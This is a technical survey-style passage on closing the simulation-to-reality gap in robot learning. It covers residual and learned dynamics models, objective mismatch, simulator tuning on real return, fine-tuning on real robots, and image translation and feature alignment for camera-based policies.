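Some errors need a new model rather than new parameter values. Suppose a real motor delivers a torque of 10 for a command of 10, but only 15 for a command of 20, because the torque levels off. The simulator assumes that torque is proportional to the command. Least squares then gives a factor of 0.8, which predicts torques of 8 and 16. Both are wrong, and more recordings at these two commands would not change the result. Randomising the factor between 0.75 and 1 covers both measurements, but the policy then also has to handle motors that are weaker than the real one at small commands or stronger at large commands.

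A better motor model removes the error directly, as it did for the Minitaur. According to He and Xu, Tan and colleagues improved the motor model first, then randomised only what remained uncertain.

Some motors are too complicated to model with a simple equation. An engineer can instead record commands, joint movements and torques, and train a neural network to predict the torque. Hwangbo and colleagues did this for ANYmal in 2019, replacing the motor equations in a rigid-body simulator with a learned network. According to He and Xu, the resulting policies worked on the real robot without further training and could get it back on its feet after a fall. The simulator still computed the rest of the physics, so the network had to learn only the motors' behaviour, which the equations described badly.

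A residual model keeps the existing simulator and learns a correction to it. If $f$ is the simulator's prediction of the next state, the corrected simulator is

$$s_{t+1} = f(s_t, a_t) + r(s_t, a_t),$$

where $r$ is a model fitted to the differences between predicted and recorded motion. Swift, a racing drone that beat human world champions in 2023, combined reinforcement learning in simulation with residual models fitted to real flights. The victories show that the whole system was fast, but they do not isolate what the residual models contributed. The MonoRace drone later reached a similar level with wide randomisation, so there is more than one way to get there.

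Another option is to correct the action before it enters the simulator:

$$s_{t+1} = f\big(s_t,\; a_t + \delta(s_t, a_t)\big).$$

ASAP, a 2025 project with the Unitree G1 humanoid, learned such a correction $\delta$ from runs on the real robot. The team then used it to fine-tune policies for agile whole-body movements, according to He and Xu. In the motor example, a simulator with a factor of 1 would need $\delta = -5$ at a command of 20, so that the simulated motor also delivers 15. The policy trains with this correction and learns to compensate for the weaker motor. The engineer leaves the correction out on the real robot, because the real motor is already weaker.

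An action correction can reproduce only effects that some action could cause. Changing the commands to a humanoid's joints can imitate a weak motor, but not every outside force on its body. A learned correction is also reliable only near the data it was trained on. If the robot was measured only at commands of 10 and 20, the correction may be wrong at 30, and a policy trained in the corrected simulator may learn to use 30 because it works well there. Repeating the measurements with the new policy, as SimOpt does, would expose such errors.

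Learned corrections resemble the random torques that Cha and colleagues used for the humanoid TOCABI, in that both use a neural network to stand in for effects that the simulator lacks. ASAP fits its network to one robot, which should leave less for the policy to tolerate. TOCABI's networks had random weights and needed no robot data, but the policy had to cope with many torques that the real robot never produces. Nobody appears to have compared the two approaches on the same humanoid, so it is unclear how much the fitted correction would increase return.

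### The most accurate simulator may not train the best policy

All of these methods fit the simulator to make accurate predictions, but the engineer wants a policy with a high return. These two aims can conflict when the simulator cannot represent everything that happens in reality.

Suppose the real floor is patchy, with a grip of 1.0 for 60% of the time and 0.5 for the rest. The robot still has to choose one speed, and a slip still earns −1. The simulator allows only one constant grip $g$, and a policy trained in it always drives at speed $g$.

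| Simulated grip | Mean squared prediction error | Robot's speed | Real return per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.15 | 0.5 | 0.50 |
| 0.8 | 0.06 | 0.8 | 0.08 |
| 1.0 | 0.10 | 1.0 | 0.20 |

The most accurate simulator, which uses the average grip of 0.8, trains the worst of these three policies, and the least accurate trains the best. At the worst policy's speed, the robot slips on every slippery patch and is slower than necessary on the rest of the floor. Researchers call this conflict between simulator accuracy and policy performance objective mismatch. Anand and colleagues say that it matters most when outcomes are random and the reward changes abruptly, and that it can persist even with plenty of data. Letting the simulated grip vary would remove the conflict in this example.

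Anand and colleagues also state exactly when an inaccurate simulator is good enough. Let $Q^*(s, a)$ be the best expected return in reality after taking action $a$ in state $s$, and let $Q^*_\xi(s, a)$ be the same quantity in a simulator with parameters $\xi$. If the optimal policy is unique, the simulator's optimal policy is also optimal in reality exactly when

$$\arg\max_a Q^*_\xi(s, a) = \arg\max_a Q^*(s, a) \quad \text{for every state } s.$$

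The simulator can therefore predict the wrong motion and returns, as long as it ranks the best action first in every state. The simulator with a grip of 0.5 meets this condition on the patchy floor.

### Tuning the simulator on real return

An engineer cannot check the condition directly without knowing the best real actions. The alternative is to judge each simulator by how well its policy performs on the robot. This creates a problem with two levels, where $\theta$ stands for the weights of the policy:

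$$\max_\xi \; J_{\text{real}}\big(\theta^*(\xi)\big) \quad \text{with} \quad \theta^*(\xi) = \arg\max_\theta J(\theta, \xi).$$

The inner level trains a policy in the simulator. The outer level changes the simulator so that the next policy earns more in reality.

BayRn, the method of Muratore and colleagues, applies this idea to the means and variances of a randomised simulator:

1. Choose five to ten training distributions at random, train a policy on each, and run each policy on the robot.
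2. Fit a Gaussian process to the results. This is a statistical model that predicts the real return for distributions nobody has tried yet, along with the uncertainty of each prediction.
3. Choose the distribution with the highest expected improvement over the best result so far.
4. Train a policy on it, measure its real return, and add the result to the data.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the return passes a set threshold or the budget runs out.

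BayRn does not try to match the robot's motion, so for the original floor robot it could settle on grips from 1.0 to 2.0, which are mostly wrong but lead to the optimal speed of 1.0. Muratore and colleagues tested it on a pendulum that a motor had to swing upright and on an arm that had to swing a ball into a cup. For the pendulum, it tuned eight numbers, the mean and variance of two masses and two lengths. Its policies transferred to both real systems. The comparisons with other methods took 700 real runs, far more than the handful in the SimOpt experiments, although that total covers every method compared. BayRn also requires training another policy for each new distribution.

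Anand and colleagues reduce this search by calculating which way to change the simulator. Let $G(\theta, \xi)$ be the gradient of the simulated return with respect to the policy's weights. When training has converged, $G = 0$. If the simulator changes slightly, the weights have to change too in order to keep $G$ at zero, which gives

$$\frac{d\theta^*}{d\xi} = -\left(\frac{\partial G}{\partial \theta}\right)^{-1}\frac{\partial G}{\partial \xi}.$$

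The floor robot with the smooth reward $1 - (v - g)^2$ is a simple case. Here $G = 2(g - v)$, whose derivative is −2 with respect to $v$ and 2 with respect to $g$. The formula gives 1, so raising the simulated grip by 0.01 raises the learned speed by 0.01. If runs on the real floor show that a slightly higher speed would earn more, the engineer should raise the simulated grip.

The full algorithm repeats four steps:

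1. Train the policy in the simulator for a while.
2. Use simulated runs to calculate how the policy would respond to a change in each simulator parameter.
3. Run the policy on the real system and estimate which changes to its weights would raise the real return.
4. Combine the two results to update the simulator.

The policy does not have to finish training before each update to the simulator. Anand and colleagues prove convergence if the policy changes faster than the simulator and the estimates of future returns change faster still.

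The method has so far been tested only in simulation, on a problem with three states and two actions, a linear system with one state, and a quadcopter moving in two dimensions. For the quadcopter, the "real" system was a second copy of the simulator, and the training copy started with half the correct mass. The first policy hovered in the wrong place. After the updates, the quadcopter reached near-optimal performance, although the fitted mass was still wrong. Fine-tuning the policy directly on the "real" copy also reduced the performance shortfall, so this test does not show that adjusting the simulator is the better use of real data.

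A wrong mass does no harm in that hovering task, but it could mislead an engineer who reuses the simulator for fast turns. Anand and colleagues suggest choosing the most accurate simulator among those that produce equally good policies.

The method also finds only a local optimum, and it assumes that the simulator and the real system have the same states. Large networks can make the matrix inverse unstable. The reward and the simulator must be smooth, so the formula does not apply to the floor robot's slip penalty, where the reward jumps. BayRn needs no derivatives, so it could handle that jump.

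### Measuring, randomising, or both

The methods differ in what they require from the robot.

| Method | Real data | What the fit tries to match |
|---|---|---|
| Least squares | Recorded commands and motion | Motion |
| BayesSim | Runs of a policy that the engineer can also simulate | A summary of the motion |
| DROPO | Almost any informative recording | The next state |
| SimOpt | A few runs of each new policy | Everything the sensors observe |
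| BayRn | Returns from runs of each new policy | Nothing; it maximises the real return |

Measurement has the clearest advantage when different parameter values require different actions and the policy cannot correct itself, as with the sliding puck. It can also show that a policy can be less cautious. But a fitted simulator describes the robot under the conditions in which the data were recorded. Manual flights may reveal little about the forces on a racing drone at full speed, and a worn or repaired robot may no longer match its old data.

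Randomisation needs no recorded data from the real robot and can protect against errors that the engineer has not measured. It suits a policy that has to work on many different robots or floors.

The racing drones of Ferede and colleagues give the most direct evidence for combining randomisation with fitting the simulator to real data. The policies that earned the highest rewards in real flight had trained with modest randomisation around parameters estimated from real flights, but the Laikago needed no randomisation.

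A sensible default is therefore to add any physics known to be missing, fit the parameters, and randomise over the error that remains. A recording not used in the fit gives a fairer estimate of this error than the original data, especially if it contains the fast or forceful movements that the task requires. If no parameter values let the simulator reproduce the recording, improving the model is better than widening the parameter ranges. Tuning the parameters to increase the policy's return on the real robot makes most sense when runs are cheap and safe, the reward is easy to measure, and making the simulator more accurate no longer improves the policies.

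## Continuing to train on the real robot

BayRn and the method of Anand and colleagues use real runs to choose a better simulator. A team can also keep training the policy itself on the robot, starting from the weights learned in simulation. This training updates the weights in response to real rewards, whereas the weights of a policy with memory stay fixed. The objective is now $J_{\text{real}}(\pi)$, so any gain in return reduces the shortfall by the same amount.

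The floor robot that trained on the wide range drives at 0.5. On the real floor, each small increase in speed earns slightly more reward, so the robot can reach almost 1.0 by trial and error without estimating the grip, though it has to slip to find the limit.

### What real training costs

Yu and colleagues ran 25 walking trials on their small humanoid, which produced fewer than 2,500 steps of data, while a single update of the policy in simulation used 20,000. They note that an earlier team trained a real four-legged robot from scratch in under two hours, but they consider this harder for a two-legged robot, which falls easily and needs someone to set it up again each time.

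*Object-Centric Residual RL for Zero-Shot Sim-to-Real VLA Enhancement* (2026) lists three requirements for learning on hardware: equipment for safe exploration, a way to reset the scene after each episode, and a way to detect rewards. A simulator provides all three with little extra effort. On a real robot, exploration also causes wear, and a person often has to reset the scene.

### Updating all the weights

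The simplest option is to continue reinforcement learning with the whole network. As, Tirumala and colleagues (2026), in *What Matters for Simulation-to-Online Reinforcement Learning on Real Robots*, studied this in more than 100 real training runs on a Franka arm, a four-legged Unitree Go1 and a remote-controlled race car. (As also led the work on SPiDR.)

They used soft actor-critic, a standard algorithm with two main parts: the actor, which is the policy, and the critic, which estimates $Q(s, a)$, the return that will follow if the robot takes action $a$ in state $s$. Both learn from a replay buffer, a store of past transitions, so the algorithm can use each real step many times.

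With common settings, the policy can get worse as soon as real training begins. As and colleagues describe a "downward spiral":

1. The critic learned its estimates in simulation, and some of them are too high for the real robot.
2. The actor shifts towards the actions that the critic overrates.
3. These actions take the robot into states for which there is little data, where the critic is even less accurate.
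4. The next update of the actor relies on these worse estimates, and the cycle repeats.

Their analysis bounds how far a wrong critic can distort one update of the actor. To a first approximation, the distortion is at most

$$\beta\,\lVert C \rVert\, q^M \lVert e \rVert,$$

where $e$ is the critic's error, $q$ is the fraction of the error that remains after one critic update, and $M$ is the number of critic updates before each actor update. The actor's learning rate is $\beta$, and $C$ measures how strongly critic errors affect the actor. If each critic update removes 10% of the error, 90% remains after one update but only 12% after twenty.

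The team therefore updated the actor once per 20 critic updates and gave it a very low learning rate. Without these two changes, none of the three robots improved. First running the unchanged policy for a few episodes to fill the buffer with real data also helped the Go1 and the car. Keeping the simulation data worked too if its share fell from half to zero during the first few episodes.

Before training in the real world, the arm could find the cube but often failed to grasp and lift it. After about ten minutes of real-world training, including resets, it succeeded almost every time. The car overshot its parking spot at first, but after 20 trials it parked faster and more precisely. The Go1 result is weaker evidence for fine-tuning because the team deliberately restricted the speed commands in simulation to leave room for improvement. A policy trained on the full range of commands transferred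 well without any real-world training.

### Keeping the simulator's ranking of states

Yin, Westenbroek and colleagues (2025), in *Rapidly Adapting Policies to the Real World via Simulation-Guided Fine-Tuning*, reduce forgetting by changing the reward. Let $V_{\text{sim}}(s)$ be the return that the simulated policy expects from state $s$ onwards. On the real robot, the reward becomes

$$\bar r = r(s) + \gamma V_{\text{sim}}(s') - V_{\text{sim}}(s),$$

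where $s'$ is the next state and $\gamma$ is the discount factor. A robot with a hammer now earns something for each movement that brings it closer to hitting the nail. Training also looks only one to four steps ahead, so the robot has to learn just the short movements that lead to better states.

The theory allows the simulator to be wrong about what each action does, as long as every state has an action on the real robot whose expected shaped reward is not negative. The robot can then follow the simulator's ranking of states to the goal.

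The team tested this on hammering a nail, inserting a table leg, and pushing a puck, a towel and a soft ball. Without training on the real robot, no policy did well, not even those that used domain randomisation, memory, DROPO or DORAEMON. With the new reward, success reached 100% on hammering and pushing within an hour, and 70% on insertion within two hours. Ordinary fine-tuning learned more slowly, and performance dropped sharply during training.

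### Freezing the policy and learning a correction

A network cannot forget what it learned in simulation if its weights never change. In residual learning, the simulated policy stays frozen and a second network learns an adjustment to its actions:

$$a_t = a_t^{\text{sim}} + a_t^{\text{correction}}.$$

*SPARR* (Guo, Akinola and colleagues, 2026) used this for ten assembly tasks in which a robot arm pushes a plug into a socket. The original policies succeeded more than 99% of the time in simulation, but policies trained this way typically reach at most about 80% on real hardware. The team ran these policies on the real robot with some random noise added to their actions, collected 20 successful runs per task, then trained the correction for half an hour. Success rose to 95–100% over 20 trials per task.

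The robot also became faster, with an average cycle time about 30% shorter than that of the uncorrected policy. One likely reason is that the method added a run to the stored demonstrations whenever it beat their median time, which gave quick successes extra weight in the training data. Part of the improvement comes from the camera images and force readings that the correction network received and the simulated policy did not. A correction network without images did worse.

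Guo and colleagues also trained another learning method for the same 20 runs and half hour, but without the frozen policy to build on. It performed poorly because it rarely reached a reward during training.

Progressive networks also keep the old weights frozen. They add a new network beside the old one, and each new layer receives outputs from the old network's layers as extra inputs. This lets the new network reuse what the old one computes about a scene, even if the new network's actions are very different. Rusu and colleagues used this design in 2017 to transfer policies that take images as input. The disadvantage is that the model grows with every new robot or task, because each one adds another network.

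### Corrections from a person

A person can also show the robot what it should have done. In *TRANSIC* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2024), a policy trained in simulation controls a real arm while an operator watches and takes over when it is about to fail. A second network learns the operator's corrections and when to apply them. Otherwise, the original policy acts alone.

The four test tasks were steps in assembling a small table. The table gives success rates over 20 trials each.

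| Task | Real runs with corrections | Before | After | Best policy trained on real data only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push the tabletop into a corner | 20 | 35% | 100% | 40% |
| Grasp a table leg | 100 | 60% | 95% | 25% |
| Insert the leg | 90 | 15% | 45% | 10% |
| Screw in the leg | 17 | 35% | 85% | 25% |

Changing the simulated policy's own weights worked much less well. In the grasping task, training it to imitate the real data lowered its success rate from 60% to 35%, and fine-tuning it with an offline reinforcement learning method lowered it to 0%. Operators intervened only about 20% of the time, so a policy that learns mostly from corrections can lose the behaviour that worked without them. More data did not always help, and one method that gives corrections extra weight had its success rate on grasping fall from 65% to 40% when its data increased from half to three-quarters of the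 full set.

This approach avoids random exploration on the robot, but it does not optimise real return directly. The correction network is trained to imitate the operator, so its training does not reward finding a faster movement than the operator's.

### When the simulated optimum avoids the better behaviour

Fine-tuning can also fail without any forgetting, if the starting policy never tries the behaviour that would earn more. Suppose a robot enters a corridor twenty steps long. At each step it can go on or leave. Leaving at once earns 0.5, and leaving later earns slightly less. If the robot reaches the end, a door opens with probability 1/4 in the simulator and 3/4 in reality, and going through it earns 1.

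The best policy in simulation leaves immediately and earns 0.5. It earns the same in reality, so its transfer drop is zero, but going on to the door would earn 0.75 on average. Further training gives the robot no reason to change, because it never sees the door. Even if it chose at random at each step whether to go on or leave, it would reach the door only about once in a million runs. Yin and colleagues' reward would not help, because the simulated value falls with every step towards the door.

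This is a simplified version of an example from Wagenmaker, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming the Sim-to-Real Gap*. They use the simulator to learn how to explore. The simulator models the corridor accurately, though not the door, so a policy trained to reach the far end in simulation also reaches it in reality. After a few dozen runs, the robot has good evidence that the door usually opens.

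The general algorithm works as follows:

1. In simulation, train a set of policies that together reach every kind of situation.
2. On the robot, run one of these policies up to a randomly chosen step, then take random actions for the rest of the episode.
3. Fit a value function to all the real data, and derive a policy from it.
4. Run both this policy and the simulated optimum on the robot, and keep the better one.

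Step 2 needs random actions because actions with different effects in reality may have the same effect in the simulator. Wagenmaker and colleagues prove that the exploratory policies get close enough to the important real states for a short random search to find them. The number of random steps needed grows only logarithmically with the horizon, so the search remains feasible.

The bound for fitted simulators applies here too: if the total variation distance between simulated and real transitions is at most $\epsilon_{\text{sim}}$, direct transfer of the simulated optimum has a shortfall of at most $2H^2\epsilon_{\text{sim}}$. To get well below the error that the simulator causes, direct transfer with random exploration can need a number of real runs that grows exponentially with the horizon $H$. With exploratory policies, the number grows only polynomially, under these assumptions:

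- The simulator and the real system have the same states, actions and rewards, and differ only in their transitions.
- In both, $d$ features of the state and action determine the transition probabilities linearly. (Researchers call this a low-rank MDP.)
- Policies in the simulator can reach every direction in the space of features. A number $\lambda$ measures how easily.
- The functions used to fit the values can represent the result of each step of dynamic programming exactly, for both systems.
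- The mismatch is small: $\epsilon_{\text{sim}} \le \lambda/(64dHA^3)$, where $A$ is the number of actions.

The last assumption is very strict. In the original version of the corridor example, $d = 4$, $A = 2$ and $\lambda = 1/4$, so for 20 steps the mismatch must be below about 1 in 164,000. With a simulator that accurate, direct transfer already has a shortfall of at most 0.005, so in this example the theorem covers only the removal of a small remaining shortfall. The bound on the number of runs contains $H^{16}$, so it is useful for showing how the number of runs needed grows, but not for planning an experiment.

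The method works far outside these limits, though. When Wagenmaker and colleagues ran their corridor example with a mismatch of 1/2, exploratory policies found the optimum quickly, while direct transfer and random exploration failed. They also tested the method on a real Franka arm that had to push a puck to the edge of a table. They trained 15 exploratory policies in simulation, rewarding them both for the task and for behaving differently from each other. Fine-tuning the ordinary simulated policy failed in all six training runs, although that policy had been trained with randomised friction. With data from the exploratory policies, all six runs succeeded, each after about 90 minutes of training on the real robot.

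The cube-grasping arm did not need exploratory policies, probably because its starting policy already reached the cube and sometimes lifted it. Before fine-tuning, a team can check whether the starting policy comes near the desired behaviour in its first runs on the real robot. If it never does, small random changes to its actions are unlikely to produce that behaviour.

### Negative transfer and fair comparisons

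He and Xu define negative transfer as doing worse than a baseline that learns only from the target system, given the same amount of target data. A policy can therefore improve during fine-tuning and still show negative transfer. If fine-tuning raises success from 10% to 40%, but training on the same real data alone would have reached 60%, then training in simulation first made the result worse.

Wagenmaker and colleagues observed negative transfer between two simulators of a robot that had to touch a hanging ball with chopsticks. The second simulator had a different control frequency and different action limits, and rewarded only a successful touch. A learner that got its exploration data from the transferred policy never touched the ball and learned nothing, while one that started from scratch improved slowly. *TRANSIC* gives an example on a real robot. In its tabletop task, a policy fine-tuned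 with offline reinforcement learning never succeeded, whereas imitation of real demonstrations alone succeeded in 40% of trials.

Several recent experiments include a baseline without simulation. *SimLauncher* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) compared reinforcement learning on a real arm with and without simulated pre-training, using 20 real demonstrations both times. *VLA Adaptation with Real and Simulated Data* (2026) made the same comparison for an arm that moves a chess king, starting from a general robot model called π0.5. *From Human Videos to Bimanual Dexterous Manipulation Data* (2026) tested a two-handed robot that poured water, swept and cleaned plates.

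| Task | Real data | Success without simulation | Success with simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move a chess king | 32 demonstrations | 0% | 28% |
| Move a chess king | 128 demonstrations | 8% | 72% |
| Pour, sweep and clean | 20 demonstrations per task | 30% | 63% |
| Place a banana on a scale | 20 demonstrations, 38 minutes of training | 20% and 58% | 100% |
| Put toast in a toaster | 20 demonstrations, 42 minutes of training | 47% and 53% | 100% |
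| Grasp a can with a robot hand | 20 demonstrations, 20 minutes of training | 65% and 82% | 100% |

The bottom three rows come from Wu and colleagues, who tested two methods without simulation. They compared the methods when their own first reached 100%, which somewhat favours it. *Pre-training Visual Dexterity in Simulation* (2026) found a similar advantage with more real data. After one to two hours of demonstrations per task, the pre-trained policy reached nearly every stage of five tasks more often than a policy trained from scratch.

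Simulation helped in these experiments, but most of them used little real data, which is where a head start matters most. With enough real data, the baseline could catch up. A fair comparison should therefore cover several amounts of data and give the baseline enough training to do its best. It should count real runs used to choose settings, and any time people spend on corrections, as part of the budget. It should also repeat the training runs, since one lucky run can decide the result. He and Xu graded transfer claims from 185 papers. About 78% of the claims came with a comparison that isolated the effect of what was transferred, but only 8% also reported how much the results varied. They found no independent replications.

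He and Xu also recommend testing what a policy retains after fine-tuning. The floor robot that has learned to drive at almost 1.0 has almost no shortfall left on the real floor, but it now slips on a floor with a grip of 0.9, which it could cross safely before. If a robot will meet other conditions later, its real-world training needs to include them.

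## Closing the gap in camera images

The floor robot gained speed on the real floor only by becoming less tolerant of variation. A policy that uses camera images can more often be both tolerant and close to optimal, because the colour of a wall seldom changes what a robot should do.

### Why appearance is easier to ignore than physics

A camera image is a function $o = f(s, c)$ of the scene's physical state $s$, such as the positions of objects, and its appearance $c$, such as colours and lighting. If the best action depends only on $s$, and the image always contains enough detail to work out $s$, then a policy that works out $s$ and takes the best action for it is optimal under every appearance. Randomising $c$ therefore causes no shortfall in performance, provided training finds the best policy. Randomising friction can cause one, because the best speed depends on the grip, which a camera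 may not reveal.

Training may still fail to find that policy. James, Wohlhart and colleagues argue in *Sim-to-Real via Sim-to-Sim* (2018) that randomising a policy's images can make a task harder than necessary, because the network has to cope with arbitrary visual changes while also learning the task.

Appearance can also carry information that the task needs. Suppose half of the real floors are glossy with a grip of 0.5, and the other half are matt with a grip of 1.0. A robot with a camera could drive at 0.5 on glossy floors and at 1.0 on matt ones, earning 0.75 per second on average. If the simulator draws gloss at random, independently of grip, the robot can't use gloss to predict grip and has to choose one speed for all floors. With the full slip penalty, a speed of 0.5 earns 0.5 on every floor, while a speed of 1.0 earns 1 on half of them and −1 on the rest, so the robot learns to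 drive at 0.5. Its transfer drop is zero, but its average shortfall is 0.25. To avoid this, the engineer has to preserve the link between gloss and grip when varying gloss, or not vary gloss at all.

### Randomised rendering

Randomised rendering first succeeded with Sadeghi and Levine's quadrotor and the object detector of Tobin and colleagues. According to He and Xu, the detector was trained without real images but was accurate enough for a robot to grasp objects. The scenes in this early work were simple, with objects such as cubes.

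Two later projects gave Kuka robot arms the harder task of picking up unfamiliar objects from a cluttered bin or tray, using one colour camera mounted over the arm's shoulder. In *Using Simulation and Domain Adaptation to Improve Efficiency of Deep Robotic Grasping* (Bousmalis, Irpan and colleagues, 2017), a network trained on plain simulated images succeeded in 24% of real grasps, and one trained on randomised images in 36%. James and colleagues found that randomisation raised real success from 21% to between 33% and 37%. Their randomised policies succeeded in 98% of simulated grasps, so success still fell by more than 60 percentage points on the real robot.

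The shapes of the simulated objects did not need to be realistic. Bousmalis and colleagues compared 1,000 objects made of randomly joined blocks with 51,300 models of furniture, vehicles and household items. In all four comparisons, training with the block objects gave a real-world success rate 2 to 6 percentage points higher.

### Aligning features with a domain classifier

Feature alignment uses real images to make a network's internal features look the same in both domains, simulation and reality. The best-known method is the domain-adversarial neural network, or DANN, which Ganin and colleagues developed. For grasping, it works like this:

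1. Pass simulated and real images through the same layers to obtain features.
2. Train one part of the network to predict from these features whether a grasp will succeed, using the images with known outcomes.
3. Train a second part, the domain classifier, to predict from the same features whether an image is simulated or real.
4. Adjust the shared layers to help the grasp prediction and to make the domain classifier worse.
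5. Repeat until the classifier can do little better than guess.

If $p_i$ is the classifier's estimate of the probability that image $i$ is real, the domain loss is

$$L = -\sum_{\text{real images}} \log p_i \; - \sum_{\text{simulated images}} \log(1 - p_i).$$

Training adjusts the classifier's weights to lower $L$ and the shared layers' weights to raise it. Steps 3 to 5 can use real images that have no grasp-outcome labels.

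### Translating simulated images into real ones

Image translation alters the simulated images themselves to make them look more like real ones. In GraspGAN, the method of Bousmalis and colleagues, a generator network redraws each simulated image, and a discriminator network is trained to distinguish the result from a real photograph. The generator is trained to produce images that the discriminator classifies as real. Without further constraints, it might also move the arm or an object, and the recorded grasp outcome would no longer match the image. The researchers therefore penalised large changes to the image, trained the generator to label the arm, tray and objects in each image, and kept the grasping network's features similar before and after translation.

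The table gives real-world grasping success rates for different amounts of labelled real data. Each figure comes from 612 grasps of 36 objects that were not in the training data. The methods in every column except the first also used about 8 million simulated samples.

| Labelled real images | Real data only | Plain simulation | Randomised simulation | Feature alignment | GraspGAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
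| 0 | – | 23.5% | 36.0% | – | 63.4% |
| 93,841 | 31.1% | 39.9% | 51.0% | 59.3% | 60.0% |
| 188,094 | 35.5% | 58.4% | 63.6% | 61.9% | 68.5% |
| 939,777 | 62.8% | 65.2% | 73.3% | 71.9% | 70.7% |
| 1,880,363 | 64.9% | 69.6% | 70.2% | 68.1% | 74.1% |
| 9,402,875 | 67.7% | 73.6% | 75.6% | 76.3% | 76.7% |

When labelled real images were available, GraspGAN also aligned the features. With 188,094 of these images, it did about as well as a network trained without simulation on all 9.4 million, about fifty times as many. With the full dataset, the four methods that used simulation were within about three points of each other. Differences of less than about five points could be due to chance, so the advantage of adaptation is clear only when labelled data are scarce.

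Combining feature alignment with randomised images gave no reliable benefit. It did worse than randomisation alone in three of the five comparisons.

The 63.4% in the top row is impressive for a network trained without real labels, but GraspGAN still used all 9 million real images to learn the translation. Those images came from about a million grasp attempts on real robots, which automatically recorded whether each attempt succeeded, so leaving out the labels saved almost no robot time. The result matters more for tasks where images are easy to collect but outcomes are hard to record.

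### Translating real images into simulated ones

James and colleagues reversed the direction of translation, so that their method, RCAN, needs no real images at all:

1. Freeze a simulated scene and render it twice, once with random textures and lighting and once in a fixed "canonical" style.
2. Train a generator to turn the random version into the canonical one.
3. Train a grasping policy in simulation, giving it both the original image and the generator's translation.
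4. On the robot, pass each camera image through the same generator.

The generator is meant to treat a real photograph as one more random version. The canonical style uses plain colours for the tray, arm and background but keeps the objects' textures, so a later system could still pick out a particular object by its looks.

The table compares RCAN with policies trained directly on simulated images, and with an earlier system trained on real grasps. All of them used the reinforcement learning algorithm QT-Opt.

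| Initial training | Success in simulation | Success on real robots | After 5,000 more real grasps | After 28,000 more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canonical simulation | 99% | 21% | 30% | – |
| Mild randomisation | 98% | 37% | 85% | – |
| Medium randomisation | 98% | 35% | 77% | – |
| Heavy randomisation | 98% | 33% | 85% | 92% |
| RCAN | 99% | 70% | 91% | 94% |
| 580,000 real grasps | – | 87% | 85% | 96% |

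Without real data, RCAN roughly doubled the success rate of direct randomisation, but the best policy in the table reached 96%, at least 26 percentage points higher than RCAN. James and colleagues suggest that RCAN works better than direct randomisation because the generator handles the visual complexity and leaves the grasping network an easier task.

Direct randomisation looks much better after 5,000 real grasps than in a zero-shot test alone. The policy from canonical simulation rose only from 21% to 30%, while two of the three randomised policies rose to 85%. The network seems to have learned features from randomised images that it could quickly adapt to the real camera, even though the policy used them badly at first.

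Translating the images also introduced a new error. A policy trained on real grasps detects when its gripper has closed on nothing, then opens it and tries again. RCAN's generator sometimes left artefacts that looked like a small object in the gripper, so the policy rarely retried. Fine-tuning restored the retrying, probably because the policy also received the original image and could learn when to rely on it.

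### A bound on the error in a new domain

Feature alignment has a theoretical basis in a bound by Ben-David and colleagues. It applies to a classifier $h$ that gives yes-or-no answers, such as whether a grasp will succeed. Let $\varepsilon_S(h)$ be its error rate in the source domain (here, simulation) and $\varepsilon_T(h)$ its error rate in the target domain (reality). Then

$$\varepsilon_T(h) \le \varepsilon_S(h) + \tfrac{1}{2}d_{\mathcal{H}\Delta\mathcal{H}} + \lambda^*.$$

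- $\varepsilon_S(h)$ is the error rate on simulated images, which the team can measure.
- $\tfrac{1}{2}d_{\mathcal{H}\Delta\mathcal{H}}$ measures how different the two sets of images are. Take any two classifiers from the permitted class $\mathcal{H}$ and compare how often they disagree on simulated images with how often they disagree on real ones. This term is the largest such difference for any pair, and unlabelled images are enough to estimate it.
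- $\lambda^*$ is the lowest total error, simulated plus real, that any single classifier in $\mathcal{H}$ can achieve. It is large if the two domains call for different answers. Measuring it requires labelled real data.

To prove the bound, let $h^*$ be the classifier that achieves $\lambda^*$. The error of $h$ on real images is at most that of $h^*$ plus the rate at which the two disagree on those images. That rate exceeds their disagreement rate on simulated images by at most $\tfrac{1}{2}d_{\mathcal{H}\Delta\mathcal{H}}$. On simulated images, the two can disagree only where at least one is wrong, so their disagreement rate is at most $\varepsilon_S(h) + \varepsilon_S(h^*)$. Combining these inequalities gives the bound.

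A DANN is trained to reduce the first two terms together. The bound then applies to the features instead of the raw images, so $\lambda^*$ also depends on the features, and aligning the features across domains can increase it.

### Perfectly aligned features that still fail

*On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues, 2019) gives an example in which alignment causes failure on a problem that one simple classifier could have solved. Each input is a single number $x$.

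| Domain | Inputs | Correct answer is "yes" when | After alignment, "yes" when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source | evenly spread from −1 to 0 | $x > -0.5$ | $z > 0.5$ |
| Target | evenly spread from 1 to 2 | $x < 1.5$ | $z < 0.5$ |

Before alignment, a classifier that outputs "yes" for $x$ between −0.5 and 1.5 makes no mistakes in either domain. Now let the feature $z$ be $x + 1$ for source inputs and $x - 1$ for target inputs. In both domains, $z$ is evenly spread from 0 to 1, so no domain classifier can do better than chance. But the correct output for a given $z$ is now opposite in the two domains, so whatever a classifier outputs is right in one and wrong in the other. Its two error rates therefore add up to 1, and a classifier that is perfect on the source is wrong on every target input.

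The bound still holds. If $\mathcal{H}$ contains all classifiers that output "yes" on one interval, alignment changes the divergence term from 1 to 0 and $\lambda^*$ from 0 to 1. This moves the whole problem from the divergence term, which a team can estimate with unlabelled images, to $\lambda^*$, which it can't estimate that way.

Alignment also causes errors when the answers merely have different proportions. Suppose that 80% of simulated grasps succeed but only 20% of real ones. With perfectly aligned features, a classifier has to predict success equally often in both domains, so its two error rates add up to at least 60%. Zhao and colleagues prove a more general lower bound, which also covers imperfect alignment:

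$$\varepsilon_S + \varepsilon_T \ge \tfrac{1}{2}\left(d_{\text{JS}}(\text{answers}) - d_{\text{JS}}(\text{features})\right)^2.$$

Here $d_{\text{JS}}$ is the Jensen–Shannon distance, which measures on a scale from 0 to 1 how much two distributions differ. The bound applies when the answers differ at least as much between the domains as the features do. It is looser than the direct count and gives 14% for the same grasping example.

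The team then trained DANNs to transfer digit recognition between three collections of images with different proportions of each digit. In all four transfers, accuracy on the target rose within the first ten iterations and then slowly fell, while accuracy on the source kept rising. Developers who track only accuracy on simulated images would therefore train for too long. They could tell when to stop by also measuring accuracy on a small labelled set of real images.

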